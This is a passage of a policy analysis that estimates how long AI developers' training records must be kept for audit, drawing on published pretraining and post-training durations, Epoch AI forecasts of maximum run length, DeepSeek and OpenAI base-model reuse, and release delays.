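When only the GPU-hours and the largest number of chips are available, adding 50% to the computed length is a reasonable correction. That would have been enough for Olmo 3, which took 12% longer than the computed 40 days, and just enough for Apertus, which took about 48% longer. DeepSeek-V3 would not have needed the correction, which gives 81 days, well over the two months that DeepSeek reported. For Llama 3.1 405B, the corrected length is 118 days, the same as if Meta had done half the work on 8,192 chips. The correction is based on very few cases and is less reliable than the run's actual dates.

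### What closed developers disclose

Companies that don't release their models' weights, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish much less about their training runs. They normally announce the release date and often the training data's cutoff date, but rarely the number of chips, the GPU-hours or the dates of the run. OpenAI, for example, explicitly withheld details of the hardware and training compute from its 2023 report on GPT-4. Without at least two of these figures, an outsider cannot calculate how long the run lasted.

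The end date of a model's pretraining data is a poor substitute for the start date of the run, because a developer can add recent data to a run that is already under way. The pretraining data for Llama 3.1 ends in December 2023, about seven months before release. If Meta began the run only when the data was complete, then pretraining, post-training and the hold before release all fitted into those seven months. If Meta added data during the run, the run may have begun before December 2023.

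EU regulators can learn more because Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires providers to document training time. Providers must give this documentation to the AI Office on request but do not have to publish it. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, so the requirement applies mainly to the companies that publish the least about their models.

However, Annex XI does not define training time. Meta's model card uses the phrase to mean GPU-hours, but it could equally naturally mean wall-clock time. A regulator who received only GPU-hours would have to do the same division as everyone else, with the same errors. To set a retention period, the regulator would do better to ask for the first and last day of each stage and the number of chips in use over time. Most developers could probably get these from their ordinary software logs, as the K2-Horizon team did.

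### How the public sample may mislead

The five runs in the table are smaller than those that most concern regulators. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, and the Apertus team estimates 6.7 × 10²⁴ for its model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use. By that rule, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Trinity Large 1.3 × 10²⁴ and Olmo 3 32B 1.1 × 10²⁴. Only the Llama run exceeds the EU's threshold, and none of the five reaches California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

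A training run's length depends on how much computation it uses relative to the combined speed of its chips, so larger runs don't necessarily take longer. A company that uses ten times as much computation as Meta did, on chips with ten times the combined speed, also finishes in 78 days. The leading companies have far more chips than the Olmo or Apertus teams, but they also plan larger runs. The table cannot show which effect is stronger, and it covers too few years to reveal a trend.

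Other biases make the published lengths too short. Developers write reports about runs that succeeded. DeepSeek and Arcee both presented their runs to show how cheaply or quickly a company can train a large model, so runs like theirs are more likely to be published than slow or troubled ones. Published GPU-hours also tend to leave out lost time, as with Apertus.

Public institutions trained Apertus and Salamandra on computers shared with other users, and their engineers had to solve problems that a company with its own cluster might avoid. These runs may have been slower than a commercial run with the same chips, so the three months Apertus took doesn't show how long a company would typically need.

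A retention period that allows only two months for pretraining is too short even for publicly described models, since two of the five runs took about 80 days or more. Four months would cover all five, including Llama 3.1 405B if Meta did no more than half the work on 8,192 chips. For closed models, four months is only a guess until their developers disclose dates, at least to a regulator.

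## Forecasting how much longer pretraining runs can become

A retention rule written now will also apply to models that developers train in 2028 or 2030. Four months covers the largest published runs but may not cover future ones. Forecasters can estimate the length of future runs by extending the past trend or by working out when a longer run stops being worthwhile. Epoch AI has done most of the public work on both methods. Its trend reaches about nine months in 2027, which is also the maximum length under its economic argument. So far, though, the largest runs with known lengths have stayed near three months.

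### The trend since 2020

Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. It selected language models from its database of notable AI models, keeping those that were among the five largest by training computation when they came out. Of these, 38 had an estimated training time. Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training time against publication date, which assumes the same percentage growth every year. It calculated the interval by repeating the fit on many random resamples of the data.

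The three main ways to put more computation into a model are more chips, faster chips and longer runs. In a separate analysis of leading models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, chip speed by 1.41 and training time by 1.53. Longer runs therefore contributed about a third of the growth in computation.

The growth rate of run length depends on which models and years the analysis includes. Epoch AI estimates a ceiling of 8.6 months. The last column of this table shows when run length would reach that ceiling at each growth rate, starting from the 90 days Epoch lists for xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025.

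| Models | Growth per year | 8.6 months reached |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models in all fields since 2010 | 1.2 times | End of 2030 |
| Notable models over about a decade | 1.3 times | Early 2029 |
| Frontier language models since 2020 | 1.4 times | Spring 2028 |
| Leading models since 2018 | 1.53 times | August 2027 |

Epoch AI's own estimate is May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. This is earlier than the third row's date because Epoch AI's fitted line was already at about four months in early 2025, when Grok 3's training run took three months.

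### Why a longer run eventually stops paying

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, set out the argument for a ceiling. A developer has a fixed budget, must finish a model by a deadline T, and chooses a start date s. An early start gives the chips more time to work. A late start lets the developer buy better chips and use better training methods. If chips and methods together improve at a constant rate g, the useful computation from the run is proportional to:

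(T − s) × e^(gs)

The first part is the length of the run, and the second is how much computation a dollar buys on the start date. To find the best start date, take the derivative with respect to s and set it to zero:

e^(gs) × [g(T − s) − 1] = 0

T − s = 1/g

The best length is therefore 1/g, whatever the deadline. If a run is longer than that, starting a little later would gain the developer more from better chips and methods than it would lose in training time. If the run is shorter, the developer would do better to start earlier.

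If only hardware improves, the best length for a training run is about 3.55 years. This is 1/g, where g = 0.281 is the rate of improvement Sevilla and colleagues used. At that rate, the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.46 years.

Better algorithms shorten it considerably. Epoch AI now assumes that algorithms improve 3 times a year, meaning that a developer needs a third as much computation each year for the same result, and that hardware improves 1.35 times a year. The two rates add up:

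g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40

1/g ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

The interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the rate for algorithms could be anywhere from 2 to 6 times a year.

This is a soft ceiling. The same formula shows how much useful computation a developer gets for its money if it chooses another length.

| Length of run | Useful computation compared with the best length |
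|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

A developer with some other reason to train for a year would give up only 6%. At 18 months it would give up 30%, which few companies in a close race would accept.

### Why the estimate fell from 15 months to 8.6

The 2022 article gave a limit of 14 to 15 months. Sevilla and colleagues took their rate of algorithmic progress from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that efficiency improved 44-fold over seven years, or g = 0.541. Adding hardware progress brings g to 0.822, which gives a best length of 1.22 years. But the 2020 study measured image recognition, and Sevilla and colleagues called the algorithmic rate the biggest uncertainty in their model. Epoch's newer figure of 3 times a year is about twice as fast, and this difference explains nearly all of the change from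 the 2022 limit.

The rate for algorithms is still very uncertain. The table keeps hardware progress at 1.35 times a year.

| Improvement in algorithms per year | Best length of run |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 15.6 months |
| 2 times | 12.1 months |
| 3 times | 8.6 months |
| 10 times | 4.6 months |
| 50 times | 2.8 months |

The lowest figure comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which measured progress with the amount of data and model size held fixed. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho includes better data and post-training, and thinks much of the measured progress may come from data. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about 3 times a year, but from the falling price of running open models, so it only indirectly supports a figure about training.

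Progress may have sped up this year. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's published figures for 13 of its models. The models' error in predicting a fixed set of text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. If better algorithms caused this, the best run length is now under 8.6 months. But more computation also reduces the error, so the sevenfold figure can't be used directly in the formula.

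### Growing budgets

AI companies' training budgets have also grown quickly, by a factor of about 2.8 a year according to the 2022 article. A developer that has to buy all its chips at the start would therefore benefit from waiting for a larger budget. On this assumption, Sevilla and colleagues calculated that the best length for a training run is 9.1 months when they included hardware progress, and 6.5 months when they also included algorithmic progress. They corrected the second figure in 2023, but the article's text still gives the old result of about 2.5 months in places. Its table has the corrected figure.

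Epoch AI now leaves budgets out of its main estimate because it thinks developers can, with some engineering work, add newly bought chips to a run already under way. If so, developers can use money that arrives later without delaying the start of the run.

In May 2026, Epoch updated its 2022 article with a case where the developer can add chips during a run but has to keep the algorithms it chose at the start. Starting later then gives all the chips in the run better algorithms, and a growing budget makes this advantage larger. With the 2022 rates, the best length is 10.2 months instead of almost 15. Putting Epoch's newer rates for algorithms and hardware into the same equation, with the 2022 rate for budgets, gives about 6.6 months. The estimate of 8.6 months may therefore be too long as a prediction, but a rule-maker can still use it as an upper limit.

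### Testing the argument against real runs

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a LessWrong post, came out of a 2023 mentorship programme in which Epoch AI researchers worked with Harvard students. Of 746 training runs from Epoch's data, it kept the 95 with enough information for most of its tests. The longest lasted six months, which contradicted only the lowest ceiling in the post, 5.4 months, which combined hardware, algorithms and budgets. The other ceilings were all above nine months.

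The reasoning behind the ceilings did much worse. If developers were weighing training time against better chips, they should have used recent ones, but the average run used a type of chip that had been on the market for 2.5 years and gave about half as much computation per dollar as the best available. Developers with longer runs should also have used less cost-effective chips than others training in the same year, but the post found no such pattern except in 2016, when there were only four runs. The results were much the same for the longest and largest runs.

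Part of the problem is that new chips arrive only every year or two, so a developer that postpones a three-month run by a few weeks will usually end up with the same chips. The model also assigns the full price of the chips to one run, although the developer can reuse them afterwards. This makes short runs look more expensive than they are.

The post gives more than 95% confidence that the model does not describe how developers chose run lengths in the past, and 85% confidence that it won't in future. It still describes the ceilings as plausible. A developer that wants to release its model sooner has a reason to train for less time than the formula suggests. As a rough alternative, the post extrapolates the trend in each year's longest run to 6.6 months in 2030.

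Epoch replied that the argument was coherent and still gave a convincing upper bound. It also cited a slower trend for notable models in general, whose training runs had lengthened by around 30% a year over the previous decade. At that rate, recent large runs of up to 90 days would grow to nine months by about 2030. Epoch accepted that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. But it expected a limit of about a year to roughly hold as long as hardware and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace.

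Accepting the reply means dropping the claim that developers follow the formula and keeping only the upper limit, which is the part that matters for record-keeping. But the test supports that limit only weakly, because almost any limit above six months would have fitted the data.

### New chips and methods during a run

The formula assumes that a developer cannot change the choices it made at the start. In practice, the developer can save a checkpoint, move the run to new chips and continue. According to people in the open-source AI group EleutherAI, OpenAI changed hardware partway through training GPT-4, which made the run longer. This account is second-hand, but switching hardware mid-run is technically possible, and it weakens the reason to wait for better hardware. Epoch AI answers that a company still has to decide when to buy its chips, and that buying early means missing better ones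 that come later.

New algorithms matter more because they account for most of g. Some, such as a different network design, are hard to introduce once training has begun, but a developer can switch to better data in the middle of a run. Only improvements that have to wait for a new run give the developer a reason to keep the current one short. If half of the progress in algorithms, measured on the formula's logarithmic scale, could go into a run already under way, g would fall to 0.85 and the best length would rise to about 14 months. If all of it could, only hardware progress would contribute to g, and the best length would be more than three years.

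If Ho is right that much of the recent progress comes from data, this could be a serious weakness in the ceiling. It also means that a very high estimate of progress, such as 10 times a year, doesn't necessarily imply runs shorter than five months.

### Developers without a fixed deadline

Few companies plan a run backwards from a fixed end date. If the start slips, they can usually release later. For example, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company did this as part of a plan to slow down AI development, not because of chip prices.

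Sevilla and colleagues argue that the result holds even if no company plans this way. Many companies start runs at different times, and in any quarter the largest new model will come from the company whose run was closest to the best length. Companies that train for much longer or shorter will fall behind.

This would work if the companies had similar budgets, but a company with far more chips can train the largest model in a short run. The leading models with known training times took about three months to train. By the formula, their developers gave up a third of the computation they could have had for the same money. They may have accepted that loss to release earlier. Competition is a better argument against very long runs, because a company that trains for 18 months loses both computation and time on the market.

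Two other considerations in the 2022 article favour shorter runs. Progress is hard to predict, so companies have reason not to commit their chips to one long project. A developer that rents a small share of a cloud company's chips can also wait and then use many of them at once for a short time.

### Whether recent runs follow the trend

Most of the growth in run lengths came before 2023. Epoch AI lists 15 days for GPT-3 in 2020, 64 for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 95 for GPT-4 in March 2023. After that, the largest runs stopped getting longer. All six listed models above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP trained for between 89 and 104 days. The latest of them, Grok 3, used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 but took five days less. If run lengths had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year from GPT-4 onwards, Grok 3 would have taken about six months.

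Some of these figures are uncertain. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the estimate of 90 to 100 days for GPT-4 comes from leaked data. But the six models came from six different companies, so an error in one figure would not change the overall pattern much.

The list ends in July 2025, and Grok 3 is its only 2025 model above the EU threshold. LG's EXAONE 4.0 trained for 133 days, close to what the trend predicts, but it used less than a hundredth of Grok 3's compute. Run lengths for the leading models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, do not appear to be public. Epoch's fitted trend implies runs of about seven and a half months by December 2026, but there is no public evidence that any developer has trained a frontier model for that long.

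Developers have been able to add chips instead of training for longer. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At a growth rate of 1.4 times a year, run lengths take about two years to double. For a while, pretraining also grew less than many people expected. Transformer attributes this to a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models. For GPT-5, OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

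Runs could start getting longer again if adding chips becomes harder. The more chips work on one model, the more data they have to exchange, and eventually this takes longer than the calculations. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that with current technology, a three-month run can't efficiently use more than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly 60 times what Grok 3 used. A developer that wanted to use more compute could train for longer on the same number of chips.

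### A ceiling for rule-makers

Twelve months is a reasonable ceiling for a single pretraining run of a frontier language model. It is about four times the length of the largest runs with known training times, and it leaves room for Epoch AI's trend to continue into 2028. Nine months would be closer to the central estimate, and Epoch's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* uses it as the top of its two-to-nine-month range. But under the formula, developers have almost no reason to stop at nine months rather than ten or twelve, so a rule based on nine months would have very little margin.

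The ceiling is a forecast of how long a run companies will find worthwhile, not a technical limit. Epoch's list already includes two runs longer than its 8.6-month estimate, although neither produced a language model. OpenAI Five, which learned to play a video game, trained for 296 days, and DreamerV3, a smaller DeepMind project, trained for 272. An institution with few chips may also have to train slowly, as with the largest Salamandra model, which took an estimated 215 days.

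A developer that knew records expired after a year could also deliberately stretch a run to 13 or 14 months, so that the first records were gone before it finished. By Epoch's figures, a 14-month run delivers about 87% as much useful computation as a run of the best length. For most companies, the later release would be a much bigger drawback than the lost computation, but a developer trying to hide something might accept both.

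A rule-maker should therefore treat twelve months as a planning figure and revise it as developers disclose real dates. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, which also assumes a one-year limit, notes that runs could last longer if developers expected algorithms and hardware to improve more slowly or investment to grow more slowly. At Gundlach's rate for algorithms, for instance, the best length would be almost 16 months. A slowdown in AI progress would therefore be a reason to lengthen the retention period, even though it might seem to make the records less urgent.

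## Adding post-training and the reuse of older base models

Under the middle definition, a training history also includes everything the developer did to the weights after pretraining. Published reinforcement-learning runs took up to about three weeks, so post-training by itself adds fairly little to the age of the oldest record. Reusing an old base model can add a year or more. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, the first records of its base model's pretraining were probably at least 13 months old, although that pretraining had taken less than two months.

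### How long reinforcement learning takes

Some of the clearest figures are for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, gives the training costs in a supplement, and the longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes that supplement. The company first made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, which took 10,400 steps and about 198 hours on 512 H800s. R1 itself took roughly 80 hours on the same chips. Creating data for fine-tuning used another 5,000 GPU-hours, which brought the total to 147,000.

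According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the Chinese company MiniMax ran reinforcement learning for longer, with the full run taking three weeks on 512 H800s. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists only 763 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning of a model for Indian languages, compared with about 17,205 GPU-hours for its supervised fine-tuning.

| Training | Chips | GPU-hours | Length |
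|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 512 H800s | 101,000 | 8.3 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 512 H800s | 41,000 | 3.3 days |
| MiniMax-M1 (2025) | 512 H800s | About 258,000, from the stated length | Three weeks |
| Indic model, reinforcement learning (2026) | H200s | 763 | 12 hours if it used 64 chips |
| Indic model, fine-tuning (2026) | H200s | About 17,205 | 11 days if it used 64 chips |

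According to DeepSeek's figures, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.8% as many GPU-hours as the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI had estimated that the reinforcement learning took a fifth as much computation as the pretraining. The difference between GPU-hours and operations doesn't explain the gap, because chips usually perform fewer operations per hour in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. DeepSeek's figure is the better one to use.

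Post-training has grown quickly relative to pretraining at DeepSeek. The company's total for V3, quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), is 2.788 million GPU-hours. Subtracting pretraining and the training on longer texts leaves about 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training, or 0.2% of the pretraining figure. For R1, the share was 5.5%, including R1-Zero and the fine-tuning data. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts that model's post-training budget at more than 10% of its pretraining budget.

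Post-training can take a lot of calendar time even when it uses a small share of the GPU-hours, because developers often run it on fewer chips. If DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 one after the other, they took 11.6 days together, about a fifth of the 54 days for V3's pretraining, which ran on four times as many chips. If V3.2's post-training used 10% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining, it would have lasted about 5 days on 2,048 chips or 22 days on 512.

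### Why post-training is harder to date

Pretraining is usually one long run, even if the software splits it into many jobs. Post-training is a series of short runs with different purposes, and some of them contribute only data to the final model. DeepSeek made R1 in four stages:

| Stage | Starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | V3 base model | Dev1 |
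| Reinforcement learning, mainly on reasoning | Dev1 | Dev2 |
| Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | V3 base model | Dev3 |
| Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | Dev3 | R1 |

In the third stage, DeepSeek started again from the base model. The model from the second stage was good at reasoning, and DeepSeek used it to write most of the 800,000 examples, but its weights did not end up in R1. Under the middle definition, R1's history therefore consists of V3's pretraining and the last two stages. The published 80 hours are not broken down by stage.

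Even a short training stage can change a model a lot. The last stage for DeepSeek's R1 had 1,700 steps, and only the final 400 included rewards for answers that people would prefer. Guo and colleagues report that this stage raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow general instructions, from 62.1 to 87.6. An auditor trying to explain the model's behavior would need the records from those few days.

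The time between runs is a bigger problem for dating a model. Before the third stage, DeepSeek generated answers, removed incorrect or unreadable ones, and had people check some of the examples. Little of this shows up in the records of training chips. The 13.3 days of post-training for the largest K2-Horizon model also exclude the gaps between stages. Release dates don't help much either. DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3, but could have started R1 as soon as it had V3's base model, before either release.

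Developers also run several branches at once. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialist models in six fields, including mathematics, programming and search, all from the same base checkpoint. The specialists then generated training data for the final model. The K2-Horizon team instead merged the weights of its specialists. The middle definition includes the K2-Horizon specialists but not DeepSeek's, even though both teams used them for much the same purpose. Whether the specialists are included doesn't change the retention period, because they are newer than their base model, but it does affect how much of the post-training an auditor can see.

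Reinforcement learning can also be hard to recognise in usage records. The model has to generate answers before the developer can train it on them, and generating answers looks much like serving users. R1-Zero produced 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 training steps, so the run switched between generating and training about 650 times. Developers often use different software for the two tasks. Unless the records link each batch of answers to the training that followed, an auditor may mistake the answer generation for ordinary use of a finished model.

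Short runs also leave fewer traces. In Shavit's worked example, each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days, so the expected number of snapshots is the run's GPU-hours divided by 240. R1's 41,000 GPU-hours would produce about 170 snapshots. The Indic model's 763 GPU-hours would produce about three, with a 4% chance of none. A system designed to catch large pretraining runs could therefore miss a small run that changed a model's behaviour.

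Finally, developers choose which checkpoints to release, and they sometimes continue training after a release. The GPU-hours for the Indic model cover only the runs that led to the released weights, which its developers call the "released lineage". They leave out tests, retries, discarded runs and experimental branches. The released lineage is close to the list that the middle definition requires, although GPU-hours alone don't provide dates. The Allen Institute for AI extended the reinforcement learning of its Olmo 3 model after release and published the result as Olmo 3.1. An audit of Olmo 3.1 has to include the extra training.

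Each published run described here fits within one month, but post-training as a whole may take longer. Allowing three months would leave room for data preparation, tests and repeated stages. The three-month figure is a guess, because developers publish chip time much more often than post-training start and end dates.

### A year of DeepSeek models from one base

DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). V3.1 followed in August 2025 and V3.2 in December 2025.

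DeepSeek's papers confirm that R1 started from V3's base model and that V3.2 started from a base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus, the last version of V3.1. V3.1's name and design suggest that DeepSeek continued from V3's weights, but that link is an assumption. If DeepSeek instead pretrained V3.1 from scratch, the history of V3.2 would begin with that newer run.

R1 is a side branch from which V3.2 inherits no weights, so an auditor tracing V3.2 would go back through V3.1 to V3 and could leave out R1. The auditor could also leave out V3.1's post-training, because DeepSeek continued training from a base checkpoint rather than the finished chatbot.

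Working backwards from V3's release gives an estimate of the oldest record's age. Pretraining took at least 54 days, as calculated earlier from its GPU-hours, and the training on longer texts took about two more, so pretraining must have begun by about the start of November 2024. It could have begun earlier, since the model's knowledge ends in July 2024. If DeepSeek started as soon as its data was complete, the first records date from about the start of August.

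| Model | Date | Age of oldest record, latest possible start | Age if pretraining began in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | Late December 2024 | 2 months | 5 months |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 2.5 months | 5.5 months |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | 9 months | 12 months |
| V3.2-Exp, an experimental version | September 2025 | 10 months | 13 months |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 13 months | 16 months |

The second estimate isn't an upper limit, because DeepSeek could have added recent data to a run already under way.

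Reuse accounts for about 11 of the 13 months. If DeepSeek had pretrained V3 twice as fast, the oldest record would have been only about a month younger when V3.2 came out. Each month that a developer keeps building on the same base model adds a month to the training history of its newest model.

DeepSeek needed little new pretraining for V3.2. It added a more efficient component for selecting which earlier parts of a text the model uses. It first trained this component for 1,000 steps on 2.1 billion tokens, with the rest of the model frozen, then trained the whole model for 15,000 steps on 943.7 billion tokens. Together, the two stages used 6.4% as much data as V3. At the speed DeepSeek reported for V3, they would take about 170,000 GPU-hours, or three and a half days on 2,048 chips. The real time was probably different, because these texts were much longer and the new component changed the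 amount of computation needed to process them.

An auditor who looked only at the latest training would therefore see a few days of continued pretraining followed by a larger post-training stage. Most of the computation in the model's history probably took place in 2024, and a developer would delete those records first. Under a six-month rule, all the records of V3's pretraining would have expired by the end of June 2025, before V3.1 came out. Under a twelve-month rule, about half of them would have expired by the start of December 2025 if pretraining began at the latest possible date, and all of them could have expired by then if it began in August 2024.

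DeepSeek also used the V3.2 base to make V3.2-Speciale, an experimental model trained only on reasoning data. Deleting the base's old records would leave a gap in the histories of both V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale.

### What OpenAI's scores reveal about its base models

OpenAI is a less certain case because it doesn't publish which of its models share a base. AI Futures' *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes most of them as modifications of one another. The group's best guess is that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 are separate base models. OpenAI then began training some of its base models to reason, starting with o1-preview and o1.

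In November 2026, OpenAI released data that narrows the possibilities. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies should use the same measure of how well their base models predict text. The company published its own scores for 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards.

The score is called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in a test text, take the probability that the model assigned to the correct token, and then take the negative natural logarithm. The average over all tokens is the score:

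log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that produced new results in mathematics. Lower scores are better, and these correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

The scores measure the base model, so two products made from exactly the same base should have the same score, however much post-training each received. A large improvement means the developer either pretrained a new base or trained an old one much further.

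*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports little difference in scores between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. Scores began improving again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 scored much better than GPT-5.2. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham put the start of the faster improvement in February 2026.

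| Models | Change in score | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except GPT-4.5 | Little | Some may share a base, but the scores can't show which |
| GPT-4.5 | Clear improvement | A new base |
| GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2 | Large improvement overall | At least one new base, or much more training of an old one |

Similar scores don't prove that two models share a base. GPT-4 and GPT-4o use different tokenizers, the software that divides text into tokens, so they probably have different base models even though their scores are close. The different tokenizers could also have distorted the comparison. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, and the researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of the measurement.

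A moderate change in score is just as ambiguous. The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase, so further training on code could improve the score without a new pretraining run. Before 2026, scores changed so slowly that a slightly better base model would have been hard to distinguish from an old one with extra training.

The most useful comparison for tracing a shared base is between GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that their prediction scores were roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 for overall capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. We would expect these results if OpenAI had built o3 on GPT-4o's base, but they are also consistent with a different base of similar quality. Any claim that o1, o3 or GPT-5 used an older base is an inference until OpenAI confirms it.

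If the inference is right, the histories are at least as long as DeepSeek's. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Suppose GPT-4o's pretraining took three months and ended just before its release. The oldest record would then have been 14 months old when o3 came out and, if GPT-5 used the same base, almost 18 months old when GPT-5 did. Adding time for GPT-4o's post-training and tests would raise both figures.

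OpenAI may now be replacing its base models more often. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years before Spud, the code name of a base model from around March 2026. gw infers from the timing of OpenAI's mathematical results that the base of GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later. gw presents this account as the default hypothesis for others to disprove, not as established fact. If that pace continued and OpenAI stopped building on the old bases, the histories of its newest models would become much shorter.

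Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a pretraining limit based on prediction scores would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. They would then have a reason to keep using their existing base models for longer. A rule-maker who introduced such a limit would also need to lengthen the retention period for compute records or arrange for someone to archive the old ones.

Developers could easily resolve this uncertainty by telling the regulator, for each release, which base model they used and when its pretraining began. They wouldn't have to disclose the model's size, data or design. A hash of the base model would let an auditor check later that two releases shared it.

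### Following a chain back to its start

An auditor can trace a model's history in five steps:

1. Compute a hash of the released weights.
2. Find the job that produced those weights and the checkpoint it started from.
3. Do the same for each earlier job. If the developer merged several sets of weights, follow all of them.
4. Note any models that supplied only training data, but trace their histories only if the audit uses the wide definition.
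5. Stop at a job that started from random weights, or at a base model whose history an auditor has already checked and archived.

For V3.2, the chain goes back from the final reinforcement learning to the fine-tuning on the specialists' data, and then to the continued pretraining. Before that come the base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus, V3's base model, and the first step of V3's pretraining. The chain does not include R1 or the specialist models.

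A developer could load an old model and call it a new run, so an auditor should check any statement that a run started from random weights. The auditor can test whether the network was untrained if the developer kept the first checkpoint and a usage record from that time contains its hash. An untrained network gives almost equal probability to every possible token. With 200,000 possible tokens, its log-perplexity is close to ln 200,000, or about 12, compared with less than 1 for the trained models on OpenAI's list.

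A developer can save a lot of storage by keeping a new model's records only as far back as an archived base model, provided the archive can replace the deleted records. The archive needs a hash of the exact checkpoint that the developer reused, the training dates, and the total computation. Later models' totals have to include that computation, since the EU counts the training behind existing weights. The archive should also cover the training data if later audits may examine it.

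The archive also has to last as long as anyone might audit a model made from that base. This could be years, but a few archived files are much cheaper to keep than raw records from thousands of chips. Having the auditor or the regulator hold a copy would be safest, because a developer could lose or change its own.

Sometimes the base model comes from another company. DeepSeek made smaller versions of R1 by fine-tuning models from Meta and from Alibaba's Qwen series on R1's outputs. One of them started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Meta had released the Llama 3.1 models in July 2024, so their pretraining records were more than six months old when DeepSeek released its version in January 2025. Anyone can compute a hash of the published weights to confirm which model DeepSeek started from, but only Meta could provide the pretraining records. If Meta had not kept them, the auditor would have to mark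 that part of the history as unverified.

How long raw records must last depends heavily on the choice of stopping point. If an auditor had archived the history of V3.1-Terminus by September 2025, an audit at the release of V3.2 in December would have needed raw records only from DeepSeek's later training. The oldest of those records would probably have been a little over three months old, because DeepSeek was already testing V3.2-Exp in September. Without the archive, raw records would have had to last at least 13 months.

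## Measuring the wait between training and release

A finished model's records age until the developer releases the model. In the cases with the best public dates, general release came between one and about seven months after pretraining ended. These figures are rough because developers publish few of the dates and journalists often confuse them.

### Four dates to keep apart

A report on a model's timeline may give the date when pretraining ended, when the developer first deployed the model internally (often an early version), when partners first got access, or when the model became generally available.

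The hold before release starts at the last change to the weights, and developers almost never publish that date. Measuring from the end of pretraining overstates the hold because it includes post-training. Measuring from first internal deployment can overstate or understate it, since staff may start using a model weeks before its training ends or weeks after.

In the earlier invented example, with general release on 1 November, the wait was five months from the end of pretraining, two months from the end of post-training and one month from partner access. Someone could accurately report any of these as "the wait before release", but only the two months from the end of post-training count as the hold.

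Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's public announcement. A more precise estimate requires looking at individual models.

### GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

OpenAI had trained GPT-4 by August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. OpenAI writes in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, that it began recruiting outside experts in August to test the model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a post by the blogger miclchen, quotes this passage in a list of testing times that miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and spot-checked. Post-training took up some of the seven months, so the finished model waited less time than that before release.

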